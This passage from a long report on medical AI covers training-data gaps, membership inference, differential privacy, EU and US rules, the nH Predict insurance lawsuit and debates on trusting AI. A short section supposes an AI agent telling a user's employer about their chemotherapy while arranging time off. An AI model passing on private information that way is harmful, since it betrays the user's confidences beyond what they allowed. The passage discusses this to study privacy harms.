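People whose records are missing from the training data avoid these risks, but the model may serve them worse. For example, a blood marker might signal a disease above 10 units in most people but above 7 in a minority group. If 950 of 1,000 training records come from the majority, a single cutoff near 10 makes the fewest mistakes overall, but the model misses sick minority patients who score between 7 and 10. A more flexible model could learn a separate cutoff for the minority group, but 50 records, only a few of them from sick patients, are not enough to set it accurately.

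Small numbers also make the failure hard to see. If the test data include 20 sick patients from the minority and the model finds 16 of them, its true detection rate could plausibly be from about 56% to 94%.

There are signs of such gaps in practice. Earlier research cited by Askari and Golnari found that chest X-ray software is more likely to classify sick patients as healthy if they are female, young, Black or on low incomes. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right* warns that tools for diagnosing skin cancer may work less well for Black patients for the same reason. But more records would not fix every gap. *Legal protection of personal health information in medical AI applications in China* describes a study in *Science* of software that was less likely to refer Black patients than white patients to a special care program. The software used predicted future costs to estimate patients'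 needs. Because the health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, more records of the same kind would have repeated the error.

Small groups are also easier to pick out. In Knolle and colleagues' audit, records from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, were more than twice as common among the 1% of emergency records most exposed to membership inference as in the whole dataset. Black patients' share of the most exposed records was 31% higher than expected. Mammograms with findings suspicious of cancer appeared among the most exposed mammograms almost 13 times as often as expected.

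Hiding demographic information from a model doesn't solve the privacy problem. When Askari and Golnari removed most of the readily detectable traces of sex, race and age from their X-ray data, membership inference worked just as well as before. Removing them did narrow the gaps between age groups in missed disease, so the technique may be worth using for fairness. The harm can also reach people outside the data. Couture, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical issues raised by artificial intelligence and big data in population health*, reviewed 243 articles and found warnings that insurers or employers might discriminate against people who never took part in the research but share characteristics with those who did. They describe much of this literature as speculative.

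### What private training costs

Differential privacy, which limits how much one person's record can change a result, is the most thorough defence against memorization and membership inference. During training, each record pushes the model in some direction. Private training caps the size of each push and adds random noise to the total. Suppose the cap is 1 and the noise is typically around 20. If 1,000 similar patients push the same way, their total can reach 1,000, and the noise hardly matters. But 10 patients with a rare disease who push another way can total at most 10, which is too small to stand out from the noise.

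In *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026) measured how much private training reduces overall diagnostic performance, using 591,884 chest X-rays from five datasets. They found that the reduction depends heavily on what the model has learned before private training begins. The table gives the average diagnostic AUC across the five datasets, multiplied by 100. A smaller ε means stronger privacy.

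| What the model learned from first | No privacy | ε up to 9 | ε up to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other patients' chest X-rays | 87.1 | 83.0 | 82.1 |
| The same X-rays, with private training | 84.4 | 77.9 | 77.2 |
| Everyday images without labels | 85.7 | 75.4 | 73.2 |
| Everyday images with labels | 84.6 | 72.6 | 66.8 |

At the strictest setting, the loss ranged from 5 points to almost 18 and was worst where data were scarce. On the smallest dataset, with 12,000 training images, the model first trained on labelled everyday images fell from 88.5 to 59.4, not far above guessing.

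The model in the top row does well because it first learned from 153,255 X-rays of other patients without any privacy protection, so the privacy guarantee covers only the patients whose images came later. Protecting everyone, as in the second row, lowers performance by another 5 points at the strictest setting, though the model still does better than one that first learned from everyday images.

According to the review *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (2025), chest X-ray and CT models perform fairly well despite the noise added to protect privacy, while models for tissue slides, skin images and disordered speech lose more performance, largely because their datasets are smaller or more varied.

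Less is known about small groups of patients, and the same review describes fairness as underexplored. Research summarized in *SoftAdaClip* (2025) found that private training reduced accuracy most for underrepresented groups. One suspected cause is the cap on how much each record can change the model during training. Unusual records tend to cause larger changes, so the cap may reduce their influence more. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues found that, in private training, starting with a model already trained on chest X-rays gave the best results for whichever age or sex group did worst. That group may still lose more accuracy than others.

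Privacy also depends on whether the guarantee covers each record or each patient. Developers usually apply it to each record, although one patient may contribute dozens. When Knolle and colleagues protected single records at ε = 1, training on a patient's old ECGs still changed many of the model's later readings. When they protected whole patients, at most two readings changed at any setting. They did this by keeping only one record per patient, which itself made the models less accurate, so better methods would probably reduce accuracy less than their figures suggest.

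### What the rules ask of developers

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices, to document where their data came from and, for personal data, why it was originally collected. They must look for gaps in the data and for biases that could harm people's health or lead to discrimination, and take steps to correct them. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. It must also reflect the setting in which people will use the system. An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

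The article is mainly about the quality of data, and some of its requirements make privacy harder to protect. A developer can't check whether a model works poorly for Black patients without knowing which patients are Black. As adopted in 2024, the article allows developers to use sensitive data to find and correct bias if no other data will do, provided that they restrict access and delete the data afterwards. Knolle and colleagues point out that the rule about the setting also encourages developers to train a model on the same population it will later serve. A patient like Alice may then be assessed by a model that has memorized her data.

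Privacy in training falls mostly under the GDPR, which already applies. According to *Protecting patient privacy in clinical foundation models*, the company that provides a model is responsible for reducing the risk of membership inference, and a company that offers the model to others shares that responsibility if its service exposes the signals an attacker needs. The AI Act doesn't explicitly mention membership inference.

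In the United States, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) is voluntary. It recommends that organizations record how they chose their data and whether the data are representative and suitable, then examine and document the system's privacy risks and its performance for different groups. It also notes that privacy techniques can reduce accuracy when data are sparse, which affects fairness, but it leaves developers to decide how much accuracy to give up and for which patients. Neither the framework nor Article 10 limits how many patients a membership attack may identify.

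## Data risks when AI decides about people

A wrong entry in a patient's own record can completely change a model's output for that patient, even though the same entry among 100,000 training records would hardly change the model. Such risks arise only when a system is in use, so fixing every problem in the training data does not remove them.

### What counts as an automated decision

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer system makes wholly or largely by itself. "Largely" is hard to apply because most systems in health care pass their result to someone who signs it.

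If an emergency department nurse always follows the urgency score that software gives each patient, the software is making the decision, even though the nurse is formally responsible for it. The overall rate of agreement is a poor measure of whether this is happening. If 50 of 1,000 scores are clearly wrong, a nurse who examines every patient and overrules 40 of those scores is making her own decisions with the software's help, yet she still agrees with it 96% of the time, compared with 100% for a nurse who overrules none. It is more useful to check how each nurse responds to the scores that are wrong.

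An insurer's tool that recommends refusing payment is harder to classify. The doctor decides if they study the file and can just as easily approve the claim, but the tool's recommendation largely determines the outcome if the doctor has two minutes per case and has to justify a decision only when disagreeing with the tool.

A chatbot that tells someone with chest pain not to see a doctor gives dangerous advice, but it doesn't make an automated decision, because the person can still go. It would make one if it controlled access to care, for instance if a clinic let it assign appointments. The harm could be the same in both cases, but a right to appeal only helps against the decision. People who get bad advice need a way to recognize that it's bad.

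### Records that are wrong, old or meant for something else

An accurate model can still be wrong about a patient whose record is out of date. Suppose a hospital record says that a patient lives with a daughter who can help with washing and dressing, but the daughter moved out last year. Software that compares the patient with people who have help at home will predict an early discharge. Testing the model on other patients wouldn't reveal the error, and correcting the hospital's record may not fix it if an insurer is still using an old copy.

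Accurate data can also mislead when people gave it for another purpose. A patient who wants to encourage a physiotherapist might say that the stairs are going well. An insurer could read the same remark as evidence that the patient no longer needs treatment. In the United States, HIPAA generally lets care providers and health plans use records for both treatment and payment without asking patients, so patients can't easily allow one use and refuse the other. Federal law mostly stops health insurers from charging people more because they are ill, but life and disability insurers can often take illness into account.

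Some data reach decision-makers through brokers, who combine and sell information from apps, public records and other sources. *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (Radway, Robert and colleagues, 2026) reports that buyers use such data to target advertisements and to determine who is eligible for public benefits. They give the example of Gravy Analytics, which the Federal Trade Commission sanctioned in 2024 for selling location data, including visits to medical offices, without people's consent. Hackers stole terabytes of the company's data the following year.

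### What a phone reveals about health

Radway and colleagues tested how much AI can work out from data that mostly have nothing to do with medicine. They recruited 465 US adults, who installed an app and let it read their contacts, calendar, current location, ten photos and, on iPhones, reminders. The researchers used two of Meta's openly available models to search these data for sensitive facts, and the app showed each participant five of the models' conclusions.

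About 8.5% of the conclusions concerned medical conditions and 2.6% mental health. One participant confirmed the app's conclusion that they had attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and took the drug Concerta. In another case, a model inferred a possible pregnancy from a calendar entry containing the word "Ultrasound". Almost a quarter of the conclusions were about "the user or someone close to them", so the person with the condition wasn't always the one who had agreed to share the data.

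Participants rated 48.8% of the conclusions as accurate, 16.7% as somewhat accurate, and 30.9% as somewhat or extremely inaccurate. These figures cover every subject, from income to religion, so they don't show how often the health conclusions were right. Vague wording such as "you or someone close to you" also makes a conclusion easier to confirm. But the researchers used only ten photos and about three minutes of computing per person, and a large company could use far more.

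A wrong guess does little harm to an advertiser, but an insurer that treated every guess as fact would judge many people on things that aren't true, and those people might never learn about the guesses. Participants seem to have disliked errors, as they were comfortable with accurate conclusions 66% of the time but with extremely inaccurate ones only 27% of the time. Many accurate conclusions were about ordinary matters such as a job. When an accurate conclusion made people uncomfortable, the most common reason was that it was sensitive.

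Before and after using the app, participants rated how comfortable they would be sharing their calendar, contacts, photos and location with a social media company. Their comfort fell for all four, most for photos and least for contacts, which few had wanted to share beforehand. Just over half (52%) said they would change how they grant permissions, while 28% said they wouldn't. Thirteen people said they would be more comfortable sharing.

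The study had no comparison group that answered twice without seeing any conclusions. Participants also knew that the study was about privacy, which may have encouraged them to sound cautious, and nobody checked their phone settings later. Still, a correct statement about a person's own medication probably had more effect than a general warning would have had. In the workplace survey experiment on differential privacy, people also responded to a concrete description of what could happen to them.

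### When an AI agent passes information on

An AI agent that answers emails or arranges meetings for its user needs access to information that the user keeps in different places for different people. If it asks the user's employer for Thursday off, it might add that the user has chemotherapy that day. The user allowed the agent to read the calendar but never meant the employer to know about the treatment.

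Asking users to approve each message is only a partial solution. *It's My Agent, Not Me* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which people with positive attitudes towards AI failed to notice harmful disclosures in an agent's drafts.

Their own experiment tested whether people set different limits for an agent than for a person. In August 2025, 169 US adults judged messages in 60 everyday situations, chosen because sharing the information would normally break a privacy norm. Each message had nine versions, which combined three levels of detail with three levels of identifying information. In one situation, someone shares news about a friend who survived partner violence. The mildest version says that "a friend of mine" is settling into a healthier routine, while the most revealing names Emily, the park where she jogs and the organization where she attended a meeting. Participants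 were randomly assigned to imagine either that a person would send the message or that the person's AI agent would send it automatically. They took the role of the sender, the recipient or the person the message was about.

Using an agent didn't make people clearly less willing to share overall, but it made identifying information matter more. Identifying themselves made no clear difference when people imagined sharing their own news directly, but when an agent would share it, the odds of accepting a fully identifying message were about 0.3 times the odds of accepting one with no identifying information, as calculated from the researchers' model. In a further analysis, recipients of such personal news were also less willing to accept fully identifying messages from an agent, by 28 to 30 percentage points. People whose information someone else was sharing showed no significant change, perhaps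 because they already rejected most messages that identified them.

Using an agent didn't significantly change how people reacted to detail. An agent writing to a friend might therefore do better to remove names than the substance of the message. That won't always work in health care, where a pharmacist needs the patient's name to fill a prescription. The experiment used imagined messages between acquaintances, so it provides little evidence about what patients would let an agent tell a hospital.

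### Advice based on part of the story

People can protect their privacy by withholding information, but the facts they most want to hide may be the most important ones for getting safe advice. Suppose someone with back pain asks a chatbot which painkiller to take, but doesn't mention taking lithium because that would suggest bipolar disorder. The chatbot recommends ibuprofen, which is reasonable for many adults but can raise the amount of lithium in the blood to a dangerous level.

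An AI system may treat a fact that nobody mentions as absent, which can be worse than treating it as unknown. Suppose 1,000 people ask about the same symptom. Fifty of them take a certain drug, and for 15 of those the symptom is a dangerous side effect. Only five of the other 950 have anything dangerous. Someone who mentions the drug has a 30% risk and should get an urgent warning. If one of the 50 doesn't mention it but the rest do, the system will group that person with the other 950 and estimate a risk of about 0.5%.

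Disguises can cause similar problems. One of Kwesi and colleagues' interviewees posed as a 65-year-old character. That may do no harm in a conversation about loneliness, but a false age could change advice about a medicine. The interviewees weren't asked for their medical records, so nobody can say how often such precautions led to worse advice.

A chatbot's operator could explain why the chatbot asks about other medicines and let people use it without an account, since it doesn't usually need a user's name to give useful advice. An insurer deciding whether to pay a claim can't offer the same anonymity.

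### An insurer, an algorithm and nursing home care

In the lawsuit *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, filed in November 2023, patients alleged that the insurer UnitedHealthcare and the care management company naviHealth, both part of UnitedHealth Group, had used a tool called nH Predict in place of doctors to refuse care. The tool compares a patient with similar past patients to estimate how much care that patient will need. The patients who sued had sought payment for post-acute care, which follows a serious illness or injury. They were covered by Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the health benefits of Medicare, the US public programme mainly for people aged 65 and over.

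UnitedHealth Group gives a different account in its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). It says that about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physiotherapists, can approve care but not refuse it. Only the 122 or so doctors employed as medical directors can refuse care, and the company says they don't rely on nH Predict when they do. A company spokesperson took the same position in 2023, saying that the tool "is not used to make coverage determinations" (Wisconsin Law Journal, 2025).

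| Claim | Who makes it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| nH Predict replaced doctors in refusing care | Patients | Disputed, with no ruling |
| Staff had to follow the tool or risk dismissal | Patients | Allegation |
| Over 90% of refused claims are reversed on appeal | Patients | Allegation |
| Only doctors refuse care, and they don't rely on the tool | Insurer | Disputed, with no ruling |
| naviHealth doesn't use the tool for rehabilitation hospitals or long-term acute care hospitals | Insurer | Accepted by a magistrate judge when deciding which documents to release |
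| Refusals of post-acute care more than doubled after 2019 | US Senate investigators | Reported finding, but the cause is unproven |

Even if 90% of appeals did succeed, that would not show that 90% of all refusals were wrong. If the insurer refuses 1,000 claims, ten patients appeal and nine win, we learn that nine refusals were mistaken but almost nothing about the 990 that nobody challenged. Patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, but the sickest may be unable to.

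The Senate evidence is stronger because it comes from the insurers' own documents. The American Hospital Association (2024) reports that UnitedHealthcare and two competitors refused prior authorization for post-acute care far more often than for other care between 2019 and 2022. According to Axios (2024), UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate rose each year as it automated the process. But naviHealth took over the work in July 2019, so the people and procedures changed along with the software. Post-acute care also includes the two kinds of hospital where the tool wasn't used. The investigators' figures are grounds for suspicion, but we can't tell from them how many refusals the tool caused.

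Even if the insurer's account is accurate, the tool could affect coverage without being used to refuse it. Coordinators use its estimates to help set the date when they next review a patient's stay. At that review, they extend the stay or refer the case to a doctor, who may end it. An estimate that is too short could therefore lead to an earlier refusal, even if the doctor never sees the estimate.

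No court has decided whether any of this broke the rules. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) let two of the patients' seven claims proceed, both based on the insurance contract. The other five failed because federal Medicare law overrides them. At that stage the judge had to assume the patients' allegations were true. The contract said that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" make decisions about care, so the remaining question is whether the insurer kept that promise, a narrower question than whether each refusal was medically right. In the Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the patients argue that members overpaid for a review process they didn't get.

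In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered the insurer to hand over documents about the tool from 2017 onwards, but deferred the question of how the tool was used (*Order*, 2026). *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the patients until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent everyone affected, and the case was to be ready for trial in December 2027. Those dates may change. On 1 September, the court let the insurer add a defence, gave the patients until 14 October to name their experts and asked both sides to propose other new deadlines (*Minute Entry*, 2026).

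### What each safeguard can correct

| Safeguard | What it can correct | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A person's ignorance that software played a part | Whether the result is right |
| Access to one's data | Hidden or unexpected information | Guesses that the company leaves out of the copy |
| Correction | A false or outdated entry | A true entry used unfairly |
| Explanation | Confusion about which facts mattered | Reasons that sound plausible but weren't the real ones |
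| Human review | A case that the software handles badly | An error that the reviewer also accepts |
| Appeal | A wrong result | The cases of people who don't appeal |

These safeguards depend on one another. Correcting the entry about the daughter won't help the patient if nobody reconsiders the decision. An appeal is difficult without an explanation, yet UnitedHealth's brief says that patients in nursing facilities get a detailed explanation of why coverage is ending only if they appeal. They have to decide whether to appeal based on a shorter notice that doesn't give the full reasons.

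Medicare patients can then go through four levels of appeal, starting with an independent review organization. Those who can't afford care in the meantime may have to go without it, and winning later can't undo the damage to their health. The patients in the lawsuit also allege that the insurer often issued a new refusal soon after losing an appeal. The judge let them sue without finishing all four levels, partly because this practice, if it happened, would make the process futile. A quick appeal, or continued payment during the appeal, would protect patients better than a fuller explanation that arrives after they have gone home.

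Human review is also of little use unless the reviewer has enough time and independence. A reviewer who sees the software's recommendation before opening the file may look mainly for reasons to agree. The reviewer could instead write down a judgment before seeing the recommendation and then compare the two, although this takes longer.

Individual appeals can't reveal a problem that affects thousands of people slightly. AJMC, a managed care journal, reports that the Senate investigators recommended audits when refusal rates rise sharply, and rules limiting how much predictive tools influence human reviewers. An audit could compare refusals before and after an insurer introduces a tool, including cases where the patient never complained.

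### What EU law requires

Article 22 of the GDPR generally gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on the person's explicit consent. When the basis is a contract or consent, people can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Using health data in any of these decisions also requires suitable safeguards and either explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest.

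A human signature does not always take a decision outside Article 22, even though the article covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In December 2023, in a case about credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. By the same reasoning, the urgency score that the nurse always follows would probably count. A doctor who really weighs the insurer's recommendation would take the decision outside Article 22, and ordinary advice from a chatbot would usually fall outside it too.

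People can also see the data a company holds about them, have errors corrected and receive "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. In February 2025 the court ruled that a company can't meet this last requirement just by handing over a complicated formula. It has to explain in understandable terms how it used the person's data, for example by showing how different data would have changed the result. The patient in the earlier example might learn that living alone would have added ten days to the predicted stay, and then notice the mistake about the daughter.

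The AI Act goes further in some respects. It gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on a high-risk system's output, even when a human made the final decision. High-risk systems also have to keep automatic logs and allow effective human oversight. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes emergency triage, and risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. It doesn't expressly include a private insurer's refusal of a single claim, so a European version of the nH Predict dispute might not be covered. Under the July 2026 amendment, the high-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The GDPR's rights already apply.

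### Keeping records for an appeal or deleting them

Deleting a patient's data soon after a decision protects the patient from later leaks, but it may also destroy evidence that the decision was wrong. The AI Act generally requires companies to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months. In *Lokken*, the alleged refusals date from 2022 to March 2024, and the court ordered the release of documents in March 2026, by which time logs kept for only six months would have been gone.

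UnitedHealth objected to handing over its oldest documents partly on privacy grounds. naviHealth had worked for other insurers before July 2019, so releasing the files would either expose the health information of people with no connection to the case or require expensive redaction. The concern is real, but the objection also shows how a company can use other patients' privacy to resist scrutiny. The court ordered the release anyway. InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* reports that the company then needed an extra month, partly because some records were nearly nine years old.

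The court didn't require the insurer to release nH Predict's data, rules or source code. The patients may therefore learn how staff used the tool but be unable to rerun it for a particular patient. To allow such a rerun, an operator would have to keep both the data and the version of the software used.

A reasonable compromise is to keep only what someone would need to check the decision: the facts the system used, its version and output, and the name of anyone who reviewed it, with their reasons. The operator would keep this record out of advertising, pricing and training, and delete it after the last deadline for a challenge. A watch service that warns of fibrillation could keep the few minutes of pulse data that triggered a warning and delete the rest of the month's data. The GDPR already supports this approach, because its right to deletion doesn't cover data needed for legal claims,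 and people can sometimes ask a company to store their data but stop using it.

Such a file would let a patient challenge a single decision. To show that a tool had replaced doctors across a company, investigators would need the files of many patients, including people who never complained and might prefer deletion. Removing names would reduce the risk to them, though dates and diagnoses could still identify some. The operator could also let patients choose early deletion. Because it too benefits when evidence disappears, it would have to tell them plainly that they might lose what they need for an appeal.

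## Whether good data handling makes an AI system deserve trust

Rules on keeping, deleting and correcting data protect patients in obvious ways. Developers and regulators often go further and treat good data handling as part of what makes an AI system trustworthy. The argument usually runs like this:

1. People should trust an AI's decisions only if the system deserves it.
2. Mishandled data wrong people or spoil decisions.
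3. Managing data risk prevents much of this harm.
4. So a system can't deserve trust unless its operator manages data risk.
5. When operators do this, people will notice and trust the system more.

Patients can't see directly whether an AI system deserves trust, so they should trust it when they have good evidence that it does. Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, imagine a trustworthy person whose surroundings a prankster has filled with evidence that they are untrustworthy. People who see only that evidence shouldn't trust the person. An expert panel reached a similar conclusion in *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care*, which recommends promoting only trust that is justified and well grounded.

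### An accurate diagnosis from data taken without permission

Suppose a developer trains a model to find breast cancer on 100,000 mammograms that women agreed to share. A rival copies the mammograms without permission and trains an identical model. Both models give the same answer for any new scan, so a doctor has equal reason to rely on either. But the rival has wronged the women, so nobody should trust the rival with another scan.

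The Royal Free hospital trust broke data protection law by sharing patients' records with DeepMind, but the formula in DeepMind's kidney app works equally well whatever the legal basis for the transfer.

The claim that mishandled data "wrong people or spoil decisions" therefore combines two problems that can occur separately. Taking data without permission is a reason to distrust the institution, while errors in the data are a reason to distrust the output. One New Zealand patient interviewed for *Exploring patient perspectives on the secondary use of their personal health information* (Dobson, Wihongi and Whittaker, 2023) suspected staff of copying and pasting old entries and said, "If they get one thing wrong, it continues." An AI that reads such a record may repeat the mistake, even if everyone who opened the record had permission.

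In practice, doctors can't easily judge a model's accuracy separately from its developer's data handling, because most of what they know about its accuracy comes from the developer. A company that takes scans without permission may also exaggerate its test results. An independent test on new patients would remove that doubt. It wouldn't settle whether a patient should use the system, because using it means giving the company another scan.

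Song, Savulescu and Dunn (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, compare two imaginary breast cancer detectors that raise the same problem.

| | Accurate detector | Weak detector |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | Below 70% |
| Developers | Show no clear commitment to fairness or openness, and don't warn users about malfunctions | Protect personal data, work to avoid bias and publish known faults |
| Doctors | Often can't interpret the results | Often can't interpret the results |
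| Law | No settled rules on liability | Well-established rules on liability |

Song and colleagues set a minimum for each important quality. A system that misses any of these minimums is untrustworthy, whatever its other strengths. If it meets them all, its overall value is

V = u₁(a₁) + u₂(a₂) + … + uₘ(aₘ),

where a₁ is its score on the first quality, such as reliability, and u₁ converts that score into a value. Both detectors are untrustworthy by this test. Song and colleagues rank the weak one lower because they put reliability first, but they concede that many people would prefer it and that different settings in the formula would reverse the order. The ranking therefore reflects the priorities they started with.

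The minimums are more useful than the ranking. With them, careful data protection can't make up for a detector that is wrong three times in ten, and accuracy can't excuse a developer who misuses scans. So good data handling alone can't make a system deserve trust. Whether it is necessary depends on whether "system" means the model or the organization that runs it. A model can produce accurate results without good data handling, but an organization that handles patients' data badly doesn't deserve to be trusted with it.

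A clean record isn't enough to establish trustworthiness. A hospital with weak passwords might go ten years without a breach because no thief happened to try. Kelp and Simion define trustworthiness as being disposed to meet one's obligations. By that definition, the hospital isn't trustworthy, because it has only been lucky, and its patients have no reason to expect that to continue.

### Whether compliance protects anyone

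"Managing data risk" can mean protecting the records or completing paperwork about how they are protected. The philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, argues that officials tend to choose performance indicators because they are easy to measure. People then work to improve the indicator. A hospital that has to shorten its waiting list may concentrate on the procedures that shorten it fastest, even if other patients need treatment more.

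The same can happen with privacy. A hospital could report that all its staff have completed privacy training while a clerk still reads a neighbour's psychiatric notes. UK Biobank had agreements with the institutions that downloaded its data, but the data still appeared on a shopping site. In the 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill gives the example of medical consent forms that patients can't understand. A signature protects the hospital from liability, so a count of signed forms mostly measures how well the hospital has protected itself.

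Checking what happened to the data would be a better measure than counting certificates. An inspector could count how many records staff opened without a medical reason, or search a sample of scans labeled de-identified for names. For a trained model, the inspector could count how many patients a simulated attack identifies. These checks cost more than counting certificates, and the results can embarrass the hospital that pays for them.

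Managing data risk can still be useful. Differential privacy, for example, limits what a model can reveal, though it also makes the model less accurate. Measures like this plausibly prevent harm because they change what people can do with data. That doesn't mean everything an organization counts as compliance prevents harm. O'Neill also admits that there is no quick way to show how much a particular form of accountability improves conduct, and that hardly anyone wants to abolish financial audits for that reason.

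### Why better handling may not increase trust

The last step of the argument is a prediction about people's behaviour. It doesn't follow from the earlier steps, because patients might never learn that an operator handles data well, might not believe it, or might not trust the system more even if they do.

The experiments on privacy promises give little support to the prediction. Telling people about audits barely changed their willingness to donate medical records, and an invented privacy technology increased trust about as much as a real one. So better protection doesn't always increase trust, and advertising can increase it even when a company has changed nothing else.

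In the 2009 lecture, O'Neill says that British institutions had spent 20 or 30 years strengthening accountability while polls generally recorded falling trust in the people under scrutiny. This is weak evidence that audits reduce trust, because trust might have fallen further without them. O'Neill had also argued in 2002 that what people tell pollsters is a poor guide to whom they trust, because people may say they don't trust hospital consultants and then complain when their operation is delayed.

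Operators have the same duty to protect data even if the prediction is wrong. A patient whose diagnosis stays confidential benefits even if they never hear about the encryption. An operator who protects data only to win trust has a reason to stop once advertising wins it just as well.

### Aiming at well-placed trust

O'Neill concludes that institutions shouldn't try to increase trust as such. In a later talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill gives the example of Bernard Madoff, the American financier whose clients trusted him too much and lost their savings in a fraud, and says that "more trust is not an intelligent aim in this life". Trusting too little also does harm, as when parents refused the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine because they thought it more dangerous than measles. The aim should be for people to trust those who deserve it and refuse those who don't.

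This aim differs from raising the average. Suppose, for example, that 500 patients use a health app that handles data carefully and 500 use one that handles it carelessly.

| | Trust the careful app | Trust the careless app | Average trust | Patients who judge correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 300 | 300 | 60% | 500 |
| After both apps advertise their privacy | 400 | 400 | 80% | 500 |
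| After patients get useful evidence instead | 450 | 100 | 55% | 850 |

Advertising raises average trust by 20 points without improving judgment overall. Evidence lowers it by five points, which a poll would show as a decline, even though 350 more patients now judge their app correctly.

Health systems can reasonably reply that they need the public's cooperation, since a trustworthy research database is of little use if nobody contributes to it. *Before and beyond trust* cites a 2018 House of Lords report that called public trust in the safe use of data "paramount" to deploying AI widely. Kelp and Simion similarly argue that if AI is better than doctors at diagnosing certain cancers, some patients who refuse to use it will be worse off.

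Deserving trust isn't enough, as the reply says, but that doesn't mean health systems should campaign for it. When England's care.data plan collapsed, people had specific objections, including the involvement of companies whose commitment to the public good they doubted. *Before and beyond trust* reports that later studies found officials hadn't taken these views seriously. Changing the plan might have answered the objections, but a publicity campaign for decisions officials had already made couldn't.

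O'Neill can also accept much of the reply, since she asks institutions to give the public evidence that non-experts can use. A conflict remains when researchers need data before such evidence exists. The law can sometimes secure cooperation without trust, as when it requires doctors to report certain infectious diseases, but it can't make patients speak frankly to a doctor or a chatbot.

### Whether anyone can trust an AI at all

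Some philosophers think a machine can't deserve trust, however well it handles data. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (Hatherley, 2020) distinguishes trust from reliance with the example of a burglar who has noticed that a homeowner goes out at nine every Monday. The burglar relies on her to leave, but doesn't trust her the way a patient in chronic pain trusts the doctor who has treated him for 15 years.

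Philosophers disagree about what the burglar's attitude lacks that would make it trust. Some say it is a belief in the other person's goodwill, while others say it is an obligation, such as a doctor's obligation to help, which entitles the patient to blame her if she doesn't try. Hatherley argues that AI meets neither condition, because it has no motives and can't bear responsibility. If it misses a fatal illness, we blame the designers, the doctor or the hospital.

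Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, reaches the same conclusion. Ryan accepts that AI fits a "rational" account of trust, on which trusting someone only means predicting their behaviour, but argues that this is just reliance. For example, women whose sexist employer treats them well because he fears a lawsuit can predict that he will behave, but they have no reason to trust him. Ryan also worries that calling an AI trustworthy makes it easier for its developers to avoid responsibility. *Misplaced trust and distrust* (2024) reports that sceptics also fear "ethics washing", the use of ethical language to make a company look better than it is.

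Kelp and Simion base their defence of trustworthy AI on functions. A heart's function is to pump blood, so there is a way it ought to work. Likewise, software designed to detect cancer ought to detect cancer, and it is trustworthy to the extent that it is disposed to do so in the way its designers intended, with no need for goodwill. They add that people commonly say they trust a new, well-maintained car and distrust a neighbour's old one, and that philosophers who deny this must explain why everyone is mistaken.

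*Ethics of AI in Medicine* treats talk of trusting AI as a metaphor for trusting the people who design or use a tool. *Intentional machines* argues that it is more than a metaphor, because a system's design carries out human intentions, which patients can judge alongside its competence and reliability. Kelp and Simion also argue that we need an account on which AI can be trustworthy, since this might help persuade people to use good diagnostic tools. That possible benefit is a reason to want the account to be true, but it doesn't support the account's truth.

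In *Medical AI*, Mainz (2023) doubts that the dispute matters. Mainz compares criticizing a medical AI for not being trustworthy to criticizing a vintage sports car for not loving its owner back, and argues that people mostly care whether the AI is consistently accurate. This is persuasive for a single diagnosis, because someone with a suspicious lump wants the right answer and cares little whether the software has goodwill towards them.

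The difference between trust and reliance may matter little when a patient reads a result, but it matters a great deal when the patient hands over data. Once a company holds a patient's scans, it can keep them, sell them or train another product on them. What it does will depend on the motives and commitments of the people in charge, and past performance is a poor guide if the company changes owners.

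### Who answers for the data

The two sides reach similar conclusions about data handling. Sceptics hold that only people and institutions can answer for how they treat data, and for the same reason Hanhart and Zohar direct trust at developers, regulators and hospitals. Kelp and Simion say that YouTube's recommendation system may be trustworthy at keeping people watching, which is its function, without being trustworthy at preventing conspiracy theories, which is not its function. By the same reasoning, a cancer detector could be trustworthy at finding tumours, but we couldn't infer from this who else sees the scans.

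Song and colleagues would assess the whole network of technology, developers, professionals and legal institutions. This fits how data move, but it can leave a patient with nobody to complain to. Kelp and Simion object that a network can treat a group unjustly even if every part of it works with perfect goodwill. Something similar can happen with privacy. A hospital removes names from its records as the law requires, a developer keeps to its contract, and a broker sells legally bought location data. If a buyer then combines the records with the locations and identifies a patient, each of the others can say it followed the rules.

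One solution is to make companies and professionals share liability for harm, without requiring the patient to prove who was careless. Song and colleagues propose this for harm caused by medical AI, and lawmakers could extend it to data. The patients Dobson and colleagues interviewed thought the health service that first collected the data should remain responsible for preventing harm from their use. This is easier for patients, who know their hospital but may never have heard of the developer. The hospital would need contracts that let it recover its costs from a company at fault, and it would have good reason to choose its partners carefully.

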